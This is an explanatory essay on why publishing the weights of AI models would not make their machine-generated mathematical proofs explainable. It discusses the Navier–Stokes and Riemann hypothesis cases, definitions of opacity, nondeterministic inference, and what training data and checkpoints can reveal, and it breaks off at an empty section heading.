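# Why open-weight models would not solve the opacity problem for machine-generated proofs

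## Machine-generated proofs and the call for open models

A machine-generated proof is a mathematical proof written by an artificial intelligence (AI) system, alone or with a person steering it. In 2026 this became the usual way to solve famous open problems. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) went through Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems and counted about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and thirteen in 2026 up to the end of November, all of them with AI.

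The systems behind these results are large language models, the programs that run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Both companies keep the inner workings of their models private, and OpenAI found its best-known result with a model that nobody outside the company could use. Many mathematicians have objected and asked the companies to be more open, with requests ranging from a list of prompts to access to the models themselves. The most far-reaching request is for open-weight models, which anyone can run by downloading their internal numbers, called weights.

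### How a language model produces a proof

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is text split into tokens (words, parts of words or symbols), and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text. A proof of several pages takes thousands of these steps.

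The function's weights, which are billions of numbers, determine what it computes. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) describes the computation inside neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, as a long sequence of matrix multiplications and similar operations. Anyone with the weights can carry out that arithmetic. Nesterov gives the examples of a network that plays chess and one that tells cats from dogs, and writes that a person cannot look at the matrices of either network and explain what insight it uses.

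The model's weights start out random. A training program then runs the model over an enormous body of existing text and compares its probabilities for each next token with the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the program changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. No programmer chooses the weights by hand or writes in a rule of algebra or a method of proof.

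This stage produces a model that continues text plausibly, but plausible mathematics is often wrong, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training software adjusts the weights to make text like the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way usually write out long working, known as a reasoning trace, before the final answer.

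Mathematics suits the method unusually well. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, points out that a program can check proofs for free, whereas in other fields a company has to pay human graders. Gamburd adds that the reward from this check does not depend on whether a person can follow the proof. This is the general method, but the exact mix used in any of the leading models is a trade secret.

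For hard problems, companies run models as agents, which use tools in a loop. Software passes the model's output to a program that runs code or fetches a paper, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. Many agents can work at once and exchange messages. Pagel compares this to a research team, in which agents propose a strategy, break it into smaller claims and attempt each one, while supervising agents compare progress and abandon dead ends. A proof produced this way does not come from a single continuous text.

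### Informal and formal proofs

The proofs in journals and textbooks are informal proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose for readers who know the field. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, observe that these proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes and rely on the community's background knowledge. Other mathematicians can check these proofs because they can understand them.

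A formal proof makes every step explicit. In the definition Nesterov gives, which goes back to David Hilbert, a proof is a finite list of statements ending with the theorem. Each statement *B* on the list is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, *A* and *A implies B*.

An informal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even takes a single line, 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). A formal proof has to define "even", use the definition to introduce *a* and *b*, cite the distributive law to factor out the 2, and then apply the definition in the other direction to conclude that the sum is even.

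No one writes research mathematics in Hilbert's own system, but over roughly the past half-century researchers have developed practical languages for writing formal proofs. The most popular today is Lean, first released in 2013. Its users maintain a shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib, and a small program inside Lean, the proof checker, accepts or rejects every step. De Toffoli and Duede note that translating a complicated theorem into such a language was close to impossible until recently. AI systems now do it in hours, so a company can publish a fully computer-checked proof before anyone has read it.

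### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. One is whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly must continue to do so. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the motion can stop being smooth, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can form a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until its velocity grows without bound in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite.

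OpenAI has given a fairly detailed but limited account of the work. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. They gave groups of agents different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups looked for a proof of smoothness and others for a breakdown.

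Nearly 100 agents settled an easier question about fluids without viscosity after about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from the other problems and gave them that solution to start from. Occasionally, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first launch, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, spent another 17 hours on the Lean version.

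OpenAI released a written proof and its Lean formalisation, which Gamburd says run to 166 pages and 616,000 lines respectively. Soon after the release, Gamburd reported that nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole written proof.

The company did not release the model or the prompts, though it offered to show the prompts to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been working on the same problem. It also did not release the roughly 130 billion tokens the agents wrote along the way, including the 2.7 million messages they exchanged. A person reading five tokens a second without sleeping would need about eight hundred years to read all that text.

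According to the account, training continued during the run, and OpenAI switched the agents to a better version when one became available. At least two sets of weights therefore contributed to the proof, which complicates any request for "the model".

The secrecy also contributed to a dispute over credit. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Outsiders cannot settle the question without seeing the training data, which releasing the weights alone would not give them.

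### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It states that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood family, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. Pagel writes that computers had confirmed this for the first 12 trillion zeros outside that family and that hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis, but nobody could prove it.

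On 20 November 2026 Alpöge published a proof found with Claude. The division of labour differed from OpenAI's. Alpöge steered the work over several weeks, starting from an older argument that settles a simpler version of the problem. Claude supplied much of the technical mathematics, including parts outside Alpöge's expertise.

The release consisted of a four-page note on Alpöge's website and a Lean archive. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in the archive. The note sketches the main idea and gives a rough timeline, but it falls far short of a prose proof. Pagel cites Alpöge's estimate that a readable version would run past 250,000 pages. Alpöge released neither that version nor the exchanges with Claude, and Claude's weights are not public.

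None of this delayed acceptance. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result within a day, after dozens of people had compiled the archive and several independent proof checkers had accepted it. Understanding has been slower. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, produced a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems, but as of 22 November it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

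OpenAI released an argument in prose and a summary of how its staff had run the agents, while Alpöge released a formal proof and an outline of the route. In both cases, outsiders could not run the model again on the same problem or inspect its inner workings.

### Who asked for openness, and for what

The first organised response came before either proof. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. A working group formed to continue the discussion published its conclusions on 2 June 2026 in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union.

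The third of the declaration's five values of mathematical research is that arguments should be transparent and open to independent checking, and that "no proprietary knowledge or equipment should be required to understand them". This standard applies to arguments, so a proof that is complete on the page can meet it even if the model that produced it is secret, and making a model fully public does not guarantee that its proofs will meet it.

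Their practical recommendations go somewhat further. They ask mathematicians to include a section in each paper disclosing the tools and computing they used, to follow the principles of open science, and to consider whether a non-proprietary system would suffice. They also ask governments to pay for public computing infrastructure, but they do not ask companies to publish weights.

The day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Peter Woit, who writes a blog at Columbia University's mathematics department, wanted to know how OpenAI had got the proof. Discussion until then had been about whether it was correct or comprehensible. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) proposed that mathematics borrow a rule from experimental science and expect anyone who uses AI agents to publish a detailed account of how they used them, whether or not the proof is formalised. For Navier–Stokes, that account would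 cover the agents, the training data, the prompts and the dates.

Woit gave three reasons: others could adopt the methods, the record would help settle who deserved credit, and journals could treat a result that came from typing in "solve problem X" differently from one that took human insight. Woit called access to the tools themselves a separate issue.

Three readers of the blog responded to the comparison with experiments. Andrew argued that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable. Michael Bussmann thought that few people could repeat such a large computation even with an open model, open prompts and open software. Woit cites estimates that it cost more than $10 million. Francesco agreed with Woit about transparency but held that reproducibility in the experimental sense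 would require openly available weights. Woit replied to Andrew that the aim was to explain how the results came about, rather than to make them reproducible, because mathematicians needed that explanation to decide what to do about the new tools.

More official requests followed. On 11 September, Tao (2026) posted a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, OpenAI's response to the declaration first prompted the idea of an advisory group. The company approached several mathematicians about an external board, but they decided to form an independent body instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). It has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, and takes no payment from AI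 companies.

Its statement, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), appeared on 29 September and drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The members begin by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. Expecting the practice to go on all the same, they then set out what a company should publish with each result that no human yet understands:

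- the name of the model, the prompts, a chain of thought (which may be a summary), the time taken and the estimated cost
- a version of the proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with credit to earlier work
- a formal proof, as far as possible
- an account of how AI came to be used on the problem and, for large batches, how many problems of similar difficulty the models failed to solve

They also encourage companies to release the model's unedited first drafts. Most of this is a run record, which documents how one particular result was produced. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) reports that the group wants equitable use of the technology, so that mathematicians are not divided into those who have the best models and those who do not. A company could provide that by giving people accounts, without releasing the weights.

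OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, only partly met these requests. It contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that 42% of the problems had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. It did disclose that it had posed about 4,000 problems in all, which gives some idea of the failure rate. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) protested that the company had ignored the advisory group's central demand, because the results again came from an internal model.

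Publishing the weights would go beyond anything in the Leiden Declaration or Woit's proposal, and it would answer the complaint about inaccessible models more completely than accounts could. It is less clear that it would give Woit the explanation of how a result came about. A company can record and share its prompts, dates and software, but it may not know what happened inside the model between the prompt and the proof. The sceptical claim is that if OpenAI and Anthropic published every weight of the models behind these proofs, the secrecy would end but the reasoning would stay unexplained. Anyone with enough computing power could run and examine the models, but nobody can yet work out from billions of numbers how a model came to write a particular proof.

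## What "opaque" means, and the argument step by step

People call AI models opaque for different reasons, and publishing the weights would remove only some of them. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which discusses systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three: the owner may keep the algorithm secret, the people looking at it may lack the technical training to read it, or the nature and scale of machine learning may make it hard to understand.

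In the sense that matters for open weights, a process is opaque if nobody can follow or explain it, even with all of it available for inspection. This opacity comes from machine learning itself, so it remains even for experts. It differs from secrecy, which publication removes, and from a reader's lack of training, which teaching removes. OpenAI's engineers can already inspect the weights of the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so if they cannot explain how it did so, secrecy is not the reason.

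### Humphreys's definition and its problems

The standard definition comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge.) The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A human who lacks the time or memory for a computation is in this position, however clever or well trained.

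Humphreys argues that computer simulations are essentially opaque because no human can examine and justify every element of the computation. Language models are clearly opaque in this sense too. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights to produce each token, with about one multiplication per weight, and writes a proof of 10,000 tokens. Producing the proof takes about a million billion multiplications. A person checking one per second would need about 32 million years.

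The definition leaves open what counts as a relevant element, and Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that this is a serious gap. If we divide a simulation into a few large stages, a scientist may well know all of them, and then the simulation is not opaque. If we divide it into individual additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that all are relevant.

The same problem arises for a language model. Any introductory course covers its large stages (read the text, run the function, pick a token). Its smallest steps are multiplications, and open weights expose all of them. Neither level of description includes what a mathematician would want to know, such as why the model tried one approach and dropped another.

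Beisbart therefore proposes a different definition, on which a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Beisbart had simulations in mind, but this definition suits language models better than the original one does, because a person can know every number in a model without understanding why it produced a given output. Since opacity is then a matter of degree, researchers could make a model less opaque without making it fully transparent.

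An earlier revised definition, by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, calls a process opaque if people cannot survey all the steps of the justification it provides. Beisbart considers this too narrow. The difference matters for mathematics because Beisbart's proposal concerns why a result came out, while Durán and Formanek's concerns whether anyone can confirm that it is right.

Whether a system is opaque also depends on who is examining it. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, points out that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time, and that it is far from obvious they could always do so afterwards. One reader of the post objected that refrigerators and phones are opaque in the same way, since most owners don't know how they work. Another replied that the owner's ignorance is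 irrelevant, and that the test is whether the relevant experts can trace a failure to its cause, which they usually can for a refrigerator.

Philosophers have not settled on one definition of opacity. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some of the opacity in machine learning does not come from limits in the skill or nature of the people examining it. Raleigh and Knoks (2025) address the question more recently in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*.

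### Knowing the arithmetic but not the method

How can someone see every operation and still lack an explanation? Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, answers by separating three kinds of transparency:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm a system follows, meaning the high-level rules that turn its input into its output.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
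- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened on one particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

A system can have any of these without the others. In Creel's example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the data stored by balloon-carried telescopes. A scientist could know the algorithm and the code perfectly and still miss the error, because it happened only in that run. For a machine-generated proof, run transparency would come from a run record. The record would include facts that a file of weights would not, such as OpenAI's switch to a newer version of its model partway through the Navier–Stokes work.

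Neural networks are opaque mainly at the functional level. Creel observes that a person with the weights and the input could trace every neuron's response and so predict the network's output, at least for a small network. (A neuron here is a simple unit that combines numbers from other units.) But the person would not learn from the trace why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. People wrote only the algorithm that trains the network, not the one the network learned.

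Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, illustrate the difference with the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and ran a program that took over a month to check them. No person could check them all by hand. But Appel and Haken had designed the program to do what they would have done themselves, and in principle they could say at any moment which case it had reached and how far the check had gone.

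Now suppose a neural network does the job instead. A mathematician trains it on examples, tests it on new ones and finds no mistakes. The network then reports that all 1,834 cases are fine. An observer might be able to tell which case it was working on, but not how it was judging the case. Duede and Davey grant that such a network is transparent in a "numerically trivial sense", since anyone can inspect its weights. They go further than Creel and count it as structurally opaque too, arguing that nobody can see how code carries out an algorithm that nobody can state.

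### The proof, the search and the computation

So far, "opaque" has described a program. In a dispute about AI mathematics, it could describe any of three things. The first is the proof text, which a reader or proof checker goes through line by line. The second is the search that led to the proof, including the prompts, failed attempts, messages between agents and staff decisions. The third is the computation inside the model, which uses the weights to produce the next token from the preceding text.

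An imagined case shows how these come apart. Suppose mathematicians had wondered for decades whether T-shaped tiles, each made of four squares, can exactly cover a ten-by-ten board. A company puts thousands of agents on the problem and publishes everything, including this proof that they cannot:

*Colour the board like a chessboard. Wherever a tile lies, it covers either one black square or three, which is an odd number. Covering the board would take 25 tiles, and 25 odd numbers add up to an odd number. But the board has 50 black squares.*

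Readers can follow the proof but not the search for it, because the agents' messages run to billions of words, more than anyone can read. Nobody can explain what in the weights produced one agent's chessboard idea, either.

In another version of the story, one person asks a chatbot the question once, and it replies with a 100,000-line formal proof that rules out the arrangements of tiles case by case. The search is clear, since it consisted of one question and one answer. But the proof is too long for a person to take in, and the model's computation is as obscure as before.

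The computation can also be clear when the proof and the process that produced it are not. For example, a twenty-line program could replace the model, placing tiles at random, recording dead ends and sharing them with other copies of itself. A student could explain every rule. But if a million copies run for a month, until their dead ends cover every case, the resulting proof may be an enormous list, and the exchanges that produced it may be too complicated for anyone to reconstruct.

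The real proofs differ in the same way. OpenAI wrote up its Navier–Stokes proof as an ordinary, if long, mathematical paper, but its agents wrote far more during the search than anyone could read. With the Riemann hypothesis, the proof text itself is an obstacle. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge has since said the figure of 250,000 pages was a joke, and that the unreleased paper is about 60,000 pages long. That is still far more than anyone could referee, and publishing Claude's weights would not shorten it.

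Conversely, people can make a proof clear without learning anything about the model. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Park's *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), nine mathematicians verified the argument and put it into human mathematical language in a companion paper published the same day. They needed the model's proof to do this, but not its weights.

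### The argument in five steps

The sceptical argument about open weights concerns the computation inside the model, at least until its last step. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Openness supplies a model's weights, and perhaps its training data and code.
2. The model's mathematical ability emerges from training, and nobody has written it down anywhere in readable form.
3. Nobody can yet translate the weights into reasons.
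4. So an open model's reasoning stays unexplained.
5. So openness does not secure the verification of the model's proofs.

The argument has no identifiable author. It circulates briefly stated, often as a single sentence, and published versions usually contain only some of the steps. The general idea predates the current models. *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford's paper on the accountability of algorithms in general, criticised the assumption that seeing a system amounts to knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

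**Premise 1** is the least controversial, though what outsiders get depends on whether a company releases only the weights or a fully open model.

**Premise 2** appears almost word for word in the 2026 essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, which states that nobody designed or planned the models' mathematical capabilities and calls them "emergent properties". The argument needs only the weaker sense of "emergent", that no programmer put the ability there.

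Understanding how a model is trained does not amount to understanding the trained model, because the central training algorithm only adjusts weights. Duede and Davey accept that there is nothing mysterious about training itself. The methods are in textbooks, and students in a first machine-learning course often write their own version of the algorithm.

The argument depends mostly on **Premise 3**. The premise was already widely accepted in March 2024, when MIT Technology Review (2024) wrote of deep learning, the technology behind language models, that "nobody knows exactly how—or why—it works". Park applies the point to mathematics. Current models show forms of abstraction and multistep problem-solving that their creators do not fully understand, and the tools for studying them reveal only fragments of how they work, with no theory connecting those fragments. Park treats outsiders' limited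 access to the models as a separate, institutional problem, which suggests that giving them access would not solve the scientific one.

Some researchers reject this way of talking. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that it is inappropriate at best to claim that nobody knows how neural networks work, because people designed and built the mechanism. A post in Communications of the ACM likewise calls deep learning a "white box" and says it seems mysterious because we fail to fit its results into familiar concepts.

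Both are right that nothing in a network is hidden from someone who has the weights. But this is structural knowledge in Creel's sense, and premise 3 is about the learned method. The post in Communications of the ACM concedes what the premise requires, because if the results do not fit concepts that people have, people cannot yet state them as reasons.

Humphreys borrows a comparison from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of output, and nobody could find turbulence or temperature in it just by reading. Physicists can still explain water because they have those higher-level concepts and know how they relate to molecules. Premise 3 is, in effect, that nobody has equivalent concepts for a large language model working on a proof. Interpretability researchers are trying to develop them, and how far they have got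 is an empirical question.

**Step 4** follows from the premises only as a claim about the present. Humphreys's essential opacity does not show that it is permanent. No human will ever check a million billion multiplications, but a good explanation would leave nearly all of them out, just as an account of turbulence leaves out individual molecules. The step also assumes that the weights, data and code are the only places to look for an explanation. Reasoning traces may be another, if they reflect what the model actually computed.

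**Step 5** is a separate inference that needs its own support, because it moves from the model to the proof. It is plainly true if it means only that publishing a model's weights does not verify a theorem. But that would hold even if researchers could explain the weights completely, so this reading does not depend on step 4. Step 4 matters only if the claim is that mathematicians cannot verify a proof until somebody explains how the model arrived at it.

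That stronger claim depends on the unstated premise that verifying a proof requires explaining its source. Mathematicians do not normally require this of one another. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schliesser's post, compared the opacity of language models to that of human experts, on whom people already rely. Journals referee mathematicians' proofs even though nobody can translate a mathematician's neurons into reasons either.

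The premise fails for the T-shaped tiles, where a reader can check the chessboard argument in a minute without knowing who or what thought of it. The premise is harder to dismiss when the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and a program checks it. Duede and Davey, who accept something close to steps 1 to 4, reject the premise even in that case. They argue that people can gain mathematical knowledge from an entirely opaque model, through a proof too complex for any human to check, as long as a transparent proof checker examines the output. Park also wants machine-checkable claims from AI systems, but warns that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question.

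## What publishing a model reveals

Premise 1 of the sceptical argument is that openness supplies a model's weights, and perhaps its training data and code. How much an outsider learns from this depends on what the company publishes, and people use "open" for very different things. *The Open-Source Advantage in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Manchanda, Boettcher et al., 2024) gives Meta's Llama 3 as an example of the most transparent kind of model, although Meta has not published its training data. *QED* (An, Ye et al., 2026) describes an open-source system for proving theorems, but only the software around the models is open. The models that produce the mathematics are closed ones made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

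Openness has four main grades. With paid access, outsiders can send prompts to a model and read its replies. With open weights, they can run the model themselves. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation. In the fourth grade, the developer adds the record of the run that produced a particular result.

| What an outsider wants to find out | Paid access | Open weights | Fully open model | Fully open model with run record |
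|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the proof or its key idea was in the training data | No | Indirect evidence only | Yes for the wording, less surely for the idea | Also what the agents looked up during the run |
| Who deserves credit | No | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Whether the model can get the result again | Only while the company offers that version | Yes, by trying again | Yes, by trying again | In principle, by an exact replay |
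| How often the model fails on similar problems | Yes, for a price | Yes | Yes | Also how often it failed before this success |
| What happens when someone alters its internals | No | Yes | Yes, at each saved stage of training | Yes, at any point in the original run |

### What paid access can settle

Outsiders can measure a model's failure rate without access to its weights. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested closed models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, each stated in Lean. A model had one attempt and $50 to prove each conjecture or its negation. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Success rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians. The problems and testing software are public, so anyone with the money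 can repeat the test.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 harder conjectures, which Bloom chose from problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. With $300 for each conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other four models settled none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and failed every time. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

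Companies rarely publish figures like these about their successes, which leaves readers with what Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator". But outsiders can measure a failure rate only if the company lets them use the model. The researchers had a version of Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI has not offered outsiders the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so they can't measure how often it fails.

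### The scientific case for open weights

Paid access is a poor basis for most other claims about a model, for three reasons given in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026).

A company can change the model behind a product's name. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of identifying prime numbers changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

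Customers use a whole product, which may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or other models to the language model they think they are testing. If the product gets better at proofs, they cannot tell which part improved.

Finally, a closed product usually returns only text, without the probabilities behind it. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something. A researcher would test whether a model's output reflects how the physical world works by comparing the probabilities of "leaves" and "water", even if the model would write neither. A mathematician could do the same with a true lemma and a version with one sign changed.

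Open weights solve most of this, because a downloaded copy does not change, runs without the company's other software, and gives the probability of every possible next token. Researchers can also use those probabilities to look for memorisation, by giving the model the first half of a published proof and measuring the probability it assigns to the second half. A very high probability suggests that the proof was in the training data, but a low one does not show that it was absent.

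With the weights, a researcher can also experiment on the model's internals, for example by setting a group of neurons to zero halfway through a proof and checking whether the next step changes. If it does, those neurons affected that step, but the result alone does not show what they were doing. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that research into a model's internal mechanisms is impossible with a closed model and "sometimes" possible with open weights, since some questions also require the training data or code. They advise researchers to use open-weight models wherever they can, and reviewers to reject papers that ignore the problems with closed ones.

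They make an exception for solutions that other people can verify, citing mathematical proofs as an example. A closed model is enough to produce a proof and to show that some AI system can solve a given problem. Their case for openness therefore concerns claims about the model, such as how reliable it is or how it works, and is no reason to doubt a theorem because a closed model proved it.

The strongest argument for publishing weights is that outsiders need them to look for an explanation inside the model, although publication does not itself produce one. If OpenAI deleted the weights behind the Navier–Stokes proof, nobody could ever study how that model worked.

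### Why running the model again may give a different proof

Even with the weights, an outsider who repeats a company's prompt will probably get different text. The software picks tokens at random, and one different word early in a proof changes the input for everything after it, so the model may end up trying another method. Michael Bussmann wrote in a comment on *A Modest Proposal* that replication would be hard without the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine those picks.

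Users can turn off the random choice by setting the "temperature" to zero, so the software always picks the most probable token. Replies to the same prompt should then be identical, but usually they are not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes giving an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

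The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the sum is rounded. If it starts with 10²⁰, subtracts 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

Servers handle requests from many users in batches, and the software divides up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. The number of other people using the server can therefore change the last digits of a probability, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. A common explanation for the varying output is that the processor's parallel parts finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this is not what happens when a language model generates text.

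The company rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and then all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version took 42 seconds for work that normally takes 26. An exact replay is therefore possible, but different hardware or software can still change the result. A laboratory that wants others to replay a proof would have to use batch-independent software during the original run.

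Reproducing what agents did takes more than reproducing the model's own computation, because their output also depends on search results, their messages to one another, and the program that runs them. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave the open model Qwen3.8-Max the same 82 open problems under two agent programs. A single AI judge, GLM-5.3, marked seven solutions correct under the first program and five under the second. Three of the problems marked solved under the first were not under the second, and one was marked solved only under the second. Some of this difference may be chance, since the model made only one attempt at each problem under each program.

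The resulting proofs can differ in substance. In Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts, GPT-6 Astra produced six disproofs of the conjecture that some infinite graphs that are very close to two-colourable nevertheless need infinitely many colours. After a first look, the researchers thought the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments. Four proofs of another conjecture also contained three, while two disproofs of a third conjecture were essentially the same. The attempts had different budgets and agent settings, so randomness may not be the only reason for the variety.

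The same model produced all three arguments against the graph conjecture, so the weights alone cannot explain why one attempt led to one argument and not another. A full explanation would also need the prompts, the settings and the random choices in that attempt.

Mathematicians can find out whether the theorem is true by checking the original proof, without rerunning the model. A rerun is useful for testing a claim about the method, for example that the model solved the problem from a plain statement of it, without hints. If the model succeeds again with a different proof, that supports the claim as well as an identical proof would. Repeated attempts, unlike an exact replay, would also show whether the first success was typical or lucky.

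### The cost of running a large model

Few outsiders could rerun the largest searches. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced the first open model with 2.8 trillion weights. Even at four bits per weight, the file is 1.4 terabytes, and just holding it in memory takes 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each. If OpenAI published the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, its competitors and perhaps a few governments could afford to repeat the search, but a mathematics department could not.

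Smaller experiments are much cheaper. Michaelov and colleagues point to public services in the United States and Europe that give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. A research group could use one to study how a model handles a single lemma, without paying for the search that led to it.

### What the training data adds

A model's weights do not show where an idea came from. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes them as only the final product of a long development process, and argues for publishing the training data, code and methods too. The paper introduces the second generation of OLMo, a family of fully open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The current generation, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

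The laboratory also publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500, along with tools that show which text the model saw at each step. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), other researchers compared 42 checkpoints from Olmo 3's three stages of training to study how the model acquired language. Researchers could use the same method to look for the point at which a model begins to use proof by induction correctly.

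*OLMoTrace* (2025) presents the most useful tool for questions of originality. The tool compares a model's reply with all of the model's training data, which for the largest OLMo 2 model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It highlights the passages that appear word for word in the data and shows the documents that contain them.

If a model had copied a proof from an obscure thesis, this tool could find the thesis. It would probably miss an argument that the model had put into new notation or translated from prose into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range of cases, from reproducing a known solution to combining known techniques in a way that counts as real research, and say it can be hard to tell where a proof falls. Tracing can help when the model has copied closely. In other cases a mathematician still has to recognise the idea, though with the full dataset they can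 check whether a particular paper was in it.

Even if the paper was in the training data, the model may not have relied on it. The most direct test would be to train the model again without that paper and see whether it still finds the proof. This would be very expensive. Training the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 runs at 1,960 tokens per second on each processor, so a single processor would need about 16 years for a trillion tokens. Researchers could avoid repeating some of the training by starting from the last checkpoint before the paper was used.

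The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof shows another limit of publishing training data. To investigate whether Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of OpenAI's products had helped the company's models, outsiders would need the published data to include customers' conversations, and most customers would object to that for good reason. For commercial models, a company may be unable to responsibly publish the training data that matters most to a dispute over credit.

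### What the run record adds

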